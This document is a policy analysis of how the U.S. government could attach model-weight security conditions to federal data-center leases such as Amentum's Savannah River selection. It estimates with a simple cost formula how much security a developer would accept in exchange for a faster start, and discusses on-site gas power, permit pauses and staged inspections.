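NNSA opened the Savannah River competition on September 30, 2025, with a deadline in early December. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), posted on December 22, gave January 9 as the closing date. On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) selected Amentum, an engineering contractor that does much of its work for the government, to negotiate a lease in phases.

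The proposed project is a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final lease award. Before construction could begin, the two sides still had to agree on terms, and the project needed permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

Starting with gas is practical for a site with so little power of its own, although ordinary gas turbines would not have met the January 2025 order's clean-power rule. But having the land doesn't give Amentum priority in buying turbines, so the opening date may depend more on which turbines it can buy, or has already ordered, than on how fast NNSA can write a lease.

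NNSA described the project as consistent with the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Here, that means pairing the data center with its own power plants so that its electricity doesn't raise costs for existing utility customers. If all 2 GW ran at once, the site could also send power to the grid, which is one of the project's stated goals.

The four competitions already included a condition of this kind. Perkins Coie reports that each requires new power generation, as part of the project or through a partnership with another company. The generation can come after the data center. At Oak Ridge, for example, a company could open its first buildings on grid power and add a power plant in a later phase.

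So the government does attach a condition to its land, but the condition is about electricity, which is easier to ask for than protection of model weights. Anyone can see a higher power bill, while a stolen model may go unnoticed for years. An inspector can measure a power plant's output with a meter, but has to test many separate protections to judge a data center's security. Most important, a developer stuck in the queue for a grid connection may want its own power plant anyway, so companies' willingness to build one is weak evidence that they would accept a condition that only adds cost.

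Being "consistent with" the pledge is also a weaker commitment than a duty in a lease. To make that commitment enforceable, NNSA would have to specify in writing how much generation Amentum must build, by when, and what happens if it is late. The move from gas to nuclear power most needs a deadline, because the data center could run on gas for decades if the reactors are never built.

NNSA, which has long experience guarding nuclear material and screening staff, could add terms on model security in the same negotiation. Neither side had committed to a final lease at the time of the announcement. But the announcement names no AI company, so NNSA would need a clause requiring any future AI tenant to accept testing terms before it moves in.

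## How much security a faster start would buy

The government can add security terms to a lease only until the developer would rather build somewhere else. How many terms a developer will accept depends on how much time federal help would save, how likely that saving is, and how much money the site would earn in that time.

### The developer's calculation

Let *v* be the value to the developer of one month of operation, and *m* the number of months that federal help would save compared with the developer's best alternative site. Let *p* be the chance that the help really saves those months. The security conditions add *d* months and cost *C*. On average the developer gains *pm* months and loses *d*, so it accepts the deal if

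*v*(*pm* − *d*) > *C*.

Suppose starting a month sooner is worth $1 billion to a developer, and federal help has a 50% chance of saving six months. The security conditions add one month. On average, the developer gains three months and loses one, for a net gain worth $2 billion. It would accept conditions that cost $1.2 billion and refuse conditions that cost $4 billion. If the conditions added three months, they would cancel the expected saving, and the developer would have no reason to accept them even if they were free.

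*C* includes only spending that the company would not have made without the deal. For example, a company that plans to screen its staff wherever it builds doesn't count the screening as a cost of the deal.

### What a month is worth

Public contracts show roughly what a month of operation is worth. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) finds that companies renting out computing power earn $9 million to $25 million a year per megawatt. Near the lower end, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company IREN $9.7 billion over an average of five years for 200 MW. At the upper end, the cloud company Nebius reports $20 million to $25 million per megawatt-year for four large deals. For 1 GW, the full range is $0.75 billion to $2.1 billion a month. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report for the research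 firm SemiAnalysis, puts the revenue from 1 GW at $10 billion to $12 billion a year, or up to $1 billion a month.

Those figures are revenue, before the developer's costs. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical site with 1 GW of computing hardware costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $0.7 billion a month. The yearly figure falls to $7 billion if the hardware lasts seven years and rises to $13 billion if it lasts three. Electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of the yearly cost under Epoch AI's assumptions, so a developer whose chips are already installed saves little by leaving them idle, and a month's delay costs it nearly a month's revenue.

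A developer that hasn't bought its chips can postpone most of these costs along with the opening, so a delay costs it only the profit it would have made. If revenue is $10 billion to $12 billion a year and costs are $8.5 billion, that profit is between $0.1 billion and $0.3 billion a month. The comparison is rough because the two estimates describe different kinds of company. If *v* is $0.2 billion, the federal help in the example is worth only $0.4 billion, and the developer would refuse even the $1.2 billion package.

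Developers usually need land and permits well before they need chips, so they may put a low value on an earlier opening when the government offers one. Preventing a last-minute delay, such as a missing transformer at a finished building, is worth much more per month saved than moving a distant opening date forward.

The AI company that will use the site may value starting a month sooner far more than its landlord does. Wang (2026), in *Semianalysis Shows SpaceX Has Everything for 10 GW 2027 AI Data Center*, relays an estimate that leading AI companies can earn about $100 million a year per megawatt by selling access to their models. For 1 GW that would be $8.3 billion a month, and the help in the example would be worth almost $17 billion. The estimate is second-hand and assumes the company can find customers for the whole site. It is also revenue, before subtracting the cost of developing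 the models. Even so, a company like OpenAI could have good reason to pay for security that a landlord like Crusoe would refuse to fund from its rent.

The AI company can also rent computing power elsewhere while it waits. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. A company with such a contract loses less from a late opening because it can serve some customers from the rented site.

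### Which variable changes the answer

Nobody has published the cost of building a site to SL5, so *C* is a guess. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) put the cost of a whole site at about $50 billion per gigawatt. The $1.2 billion package would add 2.4% to that, and the $4 billion package would add 8%.

The evidence on delays is better. According to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish report on opposition to American data centers, Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity planned for next year to open on schedule, and about 50% of the capacity planned for two years out. These figures cover the whole industry and don't measure how often federal help works, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't treat any promised date as certain.

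The table changes one variable at a time and keeps the others as they were in the example, where the help was worth $2 billion.

| Variable | Range | Reason for the range | Value of the federal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*, value of a month | $0.2 billion to $2.1 billion | From the profit of a developer that hasn't bought chips to the revenue in the best contracts | $0.4 billion to $4.2 billion |
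| *m*, months saved | 0 to 12 | From an alternative that is just as fast to one that a state has banned for a year | Less than nothing, up to $5 billion |
| *p*, chance of saving them | 0.25 to 0.6 | From a guess for disputed federal land to Goldman Sachs' figure for next year | $0.5 billion to $2.6 billion |
| *d*, months the conditions add | 0 to 3 | A guess, since no draft standard gives a figure | $3 billion down to nothing |

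The number of months saved matters most. With the other values from the example, the developer accepts the $1.2 billion package if federal help would save more than 4.4 months, and the $4 billion package if it would save more than ten. If help would save less than two months, the developer refuses any conditions, because the deal would lose time overall. A higher value per month, *v*, would only make that loss bigger. When the deal does save time, a higher *v* can justify spending more on security. At the best contract prices, six months of federal help would be worth just enough to cover the $4 billion package.

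If every variable took its most favorable value, the help would be worth about $15 billion. A government that doesn't know where a developer falls in these ranges could easily ask for too much, or give away the land for almost nothing. It could learn a lot by asking applicants for their fallback site and its expected opening date, although they would have an incentive to exaggerate how good the site is. Contracts, turbine orders and permits for that site would be harder to exaggerate.

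### When the federal route fails

The formula assumes that a developer who tries the federal route and fails ends up no later than if it had gone straight to its alternative. A developer that waits for a federal answer before doing anything else may lose months. If failure costs *l* months, the developer accepts only if

*v*(*pm* − (1 − *p*)*l* − *d*) > *C*.

Losing three months cuts the value of the help in the example from $2 billion to $0.5 billion, so the developer also refuses the $1.2 billion package.

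The Townsite project near Boulder City, Nevada, shows how this can happen. The Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency that manages much of the federal land in the West, had approved a solar project there. When the developer proposed a data center instead, the bureau approved the change without a new environmental assessment, saying the two projects were "essentially like" each other. Three residents and an environmental group appealed. KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* reports that the Interior Department's own appeals board found the projects "fundamentally dissimilar" and thought the bureau had probably broken environmental law. The bureau then withdrew its approval to reconsider. Skipping the review had given the developer a larger *m* but a much smaller *p*.

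The bureau is considering at least 17 other applications for data centers in six Western states. Congress could also restrict such projects. A bill from Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon would bar new commercial data centers on Interior Department and Forest Service land unless Congress authorized them, according to TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands*. The bill has 13 Democratic cosponsors and may never pass, but a developer planning to stay for decades also has to consider what future Congresses might do. The bill doesn't appear to cover the Energy Department's sites or military bases.

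Those sites have risks of their own, some of which the federal government can't remove. At Paducah, the Energy Department has chosen the investment firm Brookfield to lease land for a campus and NextEra Energy to build its power supply. Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* notes that the agreement for electric service also needs approval from Kentucky's Public Service Commission. The state could therefore delay the opening even though the campus is on federal land.

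A developer can limit the damage by preparing a private site at the same time. That costs money, but it keeps *l* close to zero. It also improves the developer's negotiating position, because the private site gets further along each month the government takes to decide.

### Private land and on-site gas

A developer that builds on private land can often choose the state or county that will approve it fastest. In an extreme case described by Pandey and colleagues, Elon Musk's company xAI picked a site near the border of two states, then built its power plant in Mississippi when Tennessee couldn't approve it in time. A federal lease could not have made that process much faster.

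xAI had already shown how quickly on-site generation can work. It built a cluster of 100,000 chips in four months, using gas turbines and engines mounted on trucks. It rented the turbines, which let it skip the manufacturer's queue. Others have since followed. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 GW of on-site gas generation for a site in Texas. SemiAnalysis (2026) counts more than 5 GW that Microsoft has signed for this year, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Even Google, which had been the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, is deploying 930 MW.

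Gas power costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with a data center's income. Modo Energy puts the cost at $125 per megawatt-hour for gas engines and $66 for the grid. For a site that draws 1 GW around the clock, the extra $59 comes to about $0.5 billion a year, or 2% to 6% of the revenue in the contracts Modo examined.

This limits the security conditions the government can demand in exchange for speed. Suppose a developer could open a site just as soon with gas power as with federal help connecting to the grid, and would need the gas for two years until it got a grid connection without that help. The federal help would not open the site any sooner, but it would save the developer about $1 billion in power costs. The developer would refuse security conditions costing $1.2 billion, because they would cost more than the help saved.

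The Energy Department's own sites don't offer even that saving. Its competitions require new generation, and the plan for Paducah includes up to 2 GW of natural gas. So a tenant there may have to pay for gas power, as a competitor on private land does, and for security as well. Brookfield claims that the site's existing transmission lines, water supply and roads significantly shorten the time needed to start work, but doesn't say by how much. It expects to finish the campus in 2032, though the first buildings should open earlier.

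Gas is fastest for companies that already have the equipment. Pandey and colleagues gave lead times of 18 to 36 months for turbines derived from jet engines and 15 to 24 months for large piston engines. Used industrial turbines can arrive in under a year. Installation takes a few weeks for small turbines but up to ten months for the piston engines. The air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, and permitting had already delayed one of the large sites Oracle was building for OpenAI. A developer with no equipment on order could therefore wait three years or more, and federal help might save that developer many months.

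### Sites abroad

IFP worried more about the Gulf states than about any other foreign alternative. In early 2025, it expected data centers in the United Arab Emirates to use three times as much power in 2026 as in 2022. The Gulf's public investment would help a young AI company more than it would help Google.

But moving abroad has drawbacks that a comparison of opening dates leaves out. The most experienced designers of very large data centers work in the United States. A 2023 update also extended American export controls to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East. A company could finish a building in the Gulf and then wait for permission to bring in the chips, so the opening date there is uncertain too.

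Washington can also attach security conditions to those chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested. If it requires the same protection in Abu Dhabi as in Nevada, the company can't avoid the cost by leaving, and *C* for the Nevada site falls to almost nothing. Demanding SL5 at home and much less abroad would give the company a reason to move its most sensitive models to the less secure site.

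For the same reason, a legal minimum for security at all American sites would make a bargain easier to accept. The developer's alternative to the federal site would also have to meet the minimum, so the bargain would need to compensate the developer only for protection beyond it.

### What made federal help more valuable in 2026

Three developments in 2026 made private alternatives slower, though the government's tools don't help equally with all of them.

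By July, the largest gas turbine manufacturer was taking reservations for 2031. SemiAnalysis forecast that the United States would add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with more arriving from 2028. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could be worth a lot to a developer at the back of the turbine queue. The shortage would not make federal land more valuable, because a tenant there would have to wait for the same turbines. A developer with equipment already on order would gain little from a priority order or federal land.

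Local opposition has been growing, but researchers disagree about how much it has slowed construction. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis audit that found little effect on the national total. The areas with moratoriums had about 21 GW of planned data centers. SemiAnalysis expected delays to only about 2.3 GW of that, and expected 38 GW to open nationwide in 2027.

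The two counts measure different things. The audit covered only official pauses and bans, but a project can also fail because a council rejects it or its neighbors sue. Moratoriums don't usually cancel existing approvals, so they mostly affect new projects. Michigan had 45 moratoriums, but they affected almost no planned data centers. In Pennsylvania, however, a township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for its exception, and pushed the decision into the following year.

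The national total understates how much local opposition matters for a bargain, because only new projects could still choose a federal site. Dagens PS reports that American banks now look closely at local support and permits before they lend. Federal land where local zoning doesn't apply, such as part of Oak Ridge, would remove one of the banks' worries. But a developer whose project has stalled in one county may move to one with less opposition, and that could be quicker than a federal competition.

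The Texas pause had a larger effect because it eventually blocked both grid connections and on-site gas power. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused the approval of new grid connections for data centers while the state's grid operator, ERCOT, audited them. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* puts the affected requests at 474 GW. Developers could still plan to use their own gas turbines, which need air permits from the state's environmental agency. On September 21, Abbott told that agency to stop issuing permits for data centers, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

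The agency resumed its work in November, after ERCOT finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT will present its full findings on December 10. The gas route is open again, but it isn't clear when grid connections will be approved normally again. SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Other developers are hurrying to get permits before January, when Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, becomes governor. She has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

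For a developer without permits in Texas, *m* changed several times within four months. As of July, a site using gas turbines could have opened as quickly as a federal one. By October it had no definite opening date. In November it might again be as fast, provided the permit came before January. A long moratorium would make federal sites in Tennessee or South Carolina more attractive.

Federal land in Texas might not help as much. The Army is offering 25-year leases on nine bases, including Fort Hood in Texas, according to HeadTopics' *US Military Offers Land Leases for Commercial Power Plants and Data Centers*. A tenant at Fort Hood would probably still need a state air permit for its turbines and ERCOT's approval to connect to the grid.

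The government can ask developers for the most security when their alternatives are blocked, but it has moved too slowly to do so. The Texas permit halt lasted about two months, while the Energy Department took more than fifteen months to choose a company for Savannah River after naming the site. To benefit from the next halt, the government would need a lease with finished security terms ready for a developer to sign.

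### Who would take the deal

A voluntary deal will tend to attract the companies that would give up the least. Suppose two companies both value federal help at $2 billion. One already screens its staff and keeps its weights on a separate network, so meeting the conditions would cost it another $0.3 billion. The other has weaker security and would have to spend $3 billion. The first accepts and the second refuses. The government has then provided help worth $2 billion in return for $0.3 billion of new security spending, and the second company's model is still easy to steal.

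Companies with government customers are in a similar position to the first. An AI company that runs models for the military may already have cleared staff and approved facilities, and it can spread the cost of more protection over contracts that require it. Amentum, the contractor negotiating for Savannah River, is used to government security rules and would probably accept strict terms for the building. But its acceptance would be little evidence of whether the AI company that eventually rents the building would accept terms for its models.

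A developer that publishes its models' weights has even less to lose by promising to guard them at the site, since anyone can already download them. It would get the faster start and give the public no protection in return. The government can prevent this by limiting the deal to sites that will hold unpublished models above a certain level of capability.

Differences in *m* also affect which companies accept. Microsoft, with more than 5 GW of its own generation under contract, has little need for federal power, while a newer company without turbines, land or a strong credit rating might gain a year. A government that wants to protect the most capable models may therefore have to make a larger offer to companies that have little need for its help.

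A larger offer would bring in more companies. In the example, raising the time saved from six months to twelve would increase the value of the help to $5 billion, and the company that needed $3 billion of security work would accept. But the company that needed only $0.3 billion of work would also get twelve months, though a smaller offer would have been enough. The government could avoid some of this waste by offering two levels of help. Ordinary help would require protection against criminals and insiders, while the scarcest help, such as priority for turbines, would go only to a building that could resist a leading state. Few companies could already claim to meet the second level.

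It could also score applicants by how much they promised to improve. This would get more new security for each month of help, but it would reward companies for having neglected security. Others might delay improvements until they had a deal. Scoring the final level of protection would be fairer and easier to inspect. It would give some help to companies that would have been secure anyway, though their rivals would then have a reason to catch up before the next competition.

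Signing up a company that already meets the standard still has some value, because the lease would stop it from cutting its security later. Over 25 years, that protection is worth more than it looks at signing, particularly if the company runs short of money or falls behind its rivals. But because these leases only preserve existing security, the government shouldn't judge how much security has improved by the number of leases signed.

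### Permits come first and tests come later

A developer needs the land and permits before it can build, but an inspector can't test a data center's security until it exists, which may be two or three years later. Once the site is open, the developer has already received the months it was promised, so *m* no longer gives it a reason to keep spending on security. It then weighs the cost of complying only against the penalty for not complying.

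If that penalty is a forfeited deposit, its required size depends on how likely inspectors are to notice a violation. Suppose a company could save $0.4 billion by skipping some of the agreed protections, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of noticing. Skipping them would lose the company money on average if the deposit were more than $0.8 billion. If inspectors had only a 20% chance of noticing, the deposit would have to be more than $2 billion. Improving inspections is cheaper than requiring such a large deposit, which would itself become part of *C*.

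The government could avoid some of the problem by spreading out its help. IFP's idea of paying out federal loans in installments would work for security as well as for power plants. Each installment, or each new piece of land, would depend on passing the security tests that were possible by then.

| Point in the project | What the government can check | What it can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing the lease | The class of attacker the site must stop, and which companies are bound | The land |
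| Before construction | Plans for shielding, entrances and separate networks | Permission to build |
| When a building is finished | Whether the shielding and doors work as designed | Land or federal money for the next building |
| Before a protected model arrives | Staff screening, limits on outgoing data, and a test attack | Permission to bring in the model |
| During operation | Repeated test attacks, entry logs and new tenants | Later phases, new models and the deposit |

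Large campuses suit this method because companies build them in parts. NNSA is negotiating a phased lease at Savannah River, and NextEra plans to add generation at Paducah in stages as the campus grows. If a 1 GW campus had eight buildings, the government could let the developer start the third only after the first had passed its tests. The developer would still have most of its expected income ahead of it, so it would have a strong reason to fix any problems. By the eighth building the government would have little of this leverage left, and it would have to enforce later duties through the deposit and its permission to bring in new models.

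These stages must not leave a finished site idle. If a 1 GW site would bring in $1 billion a month in revenue, a two-month delay in inspection costs the developer $2 billion, the full value of the help in the example. The lease could let the developer open with less sensitive models if the government missed its deadline, but still ban protected models until the test was done.

Staging can also make expensive conditions easier for a developer to accept. In the original formula, the company pays all of *C* whether or not it gets the faster start. Suppose a $3 billion package requires $0.8 billion of design work upfront and $2.2 billion of construction and equipment later. The company may leave without paying the second part if the government fails to deliver the promised approvals. With a 50% chance of getting them, its expected cost is $1.9 billion, just below the $2 billion it expects to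 gain, so it accepts a package it would have refused if it had to commit to the full cost at the start.
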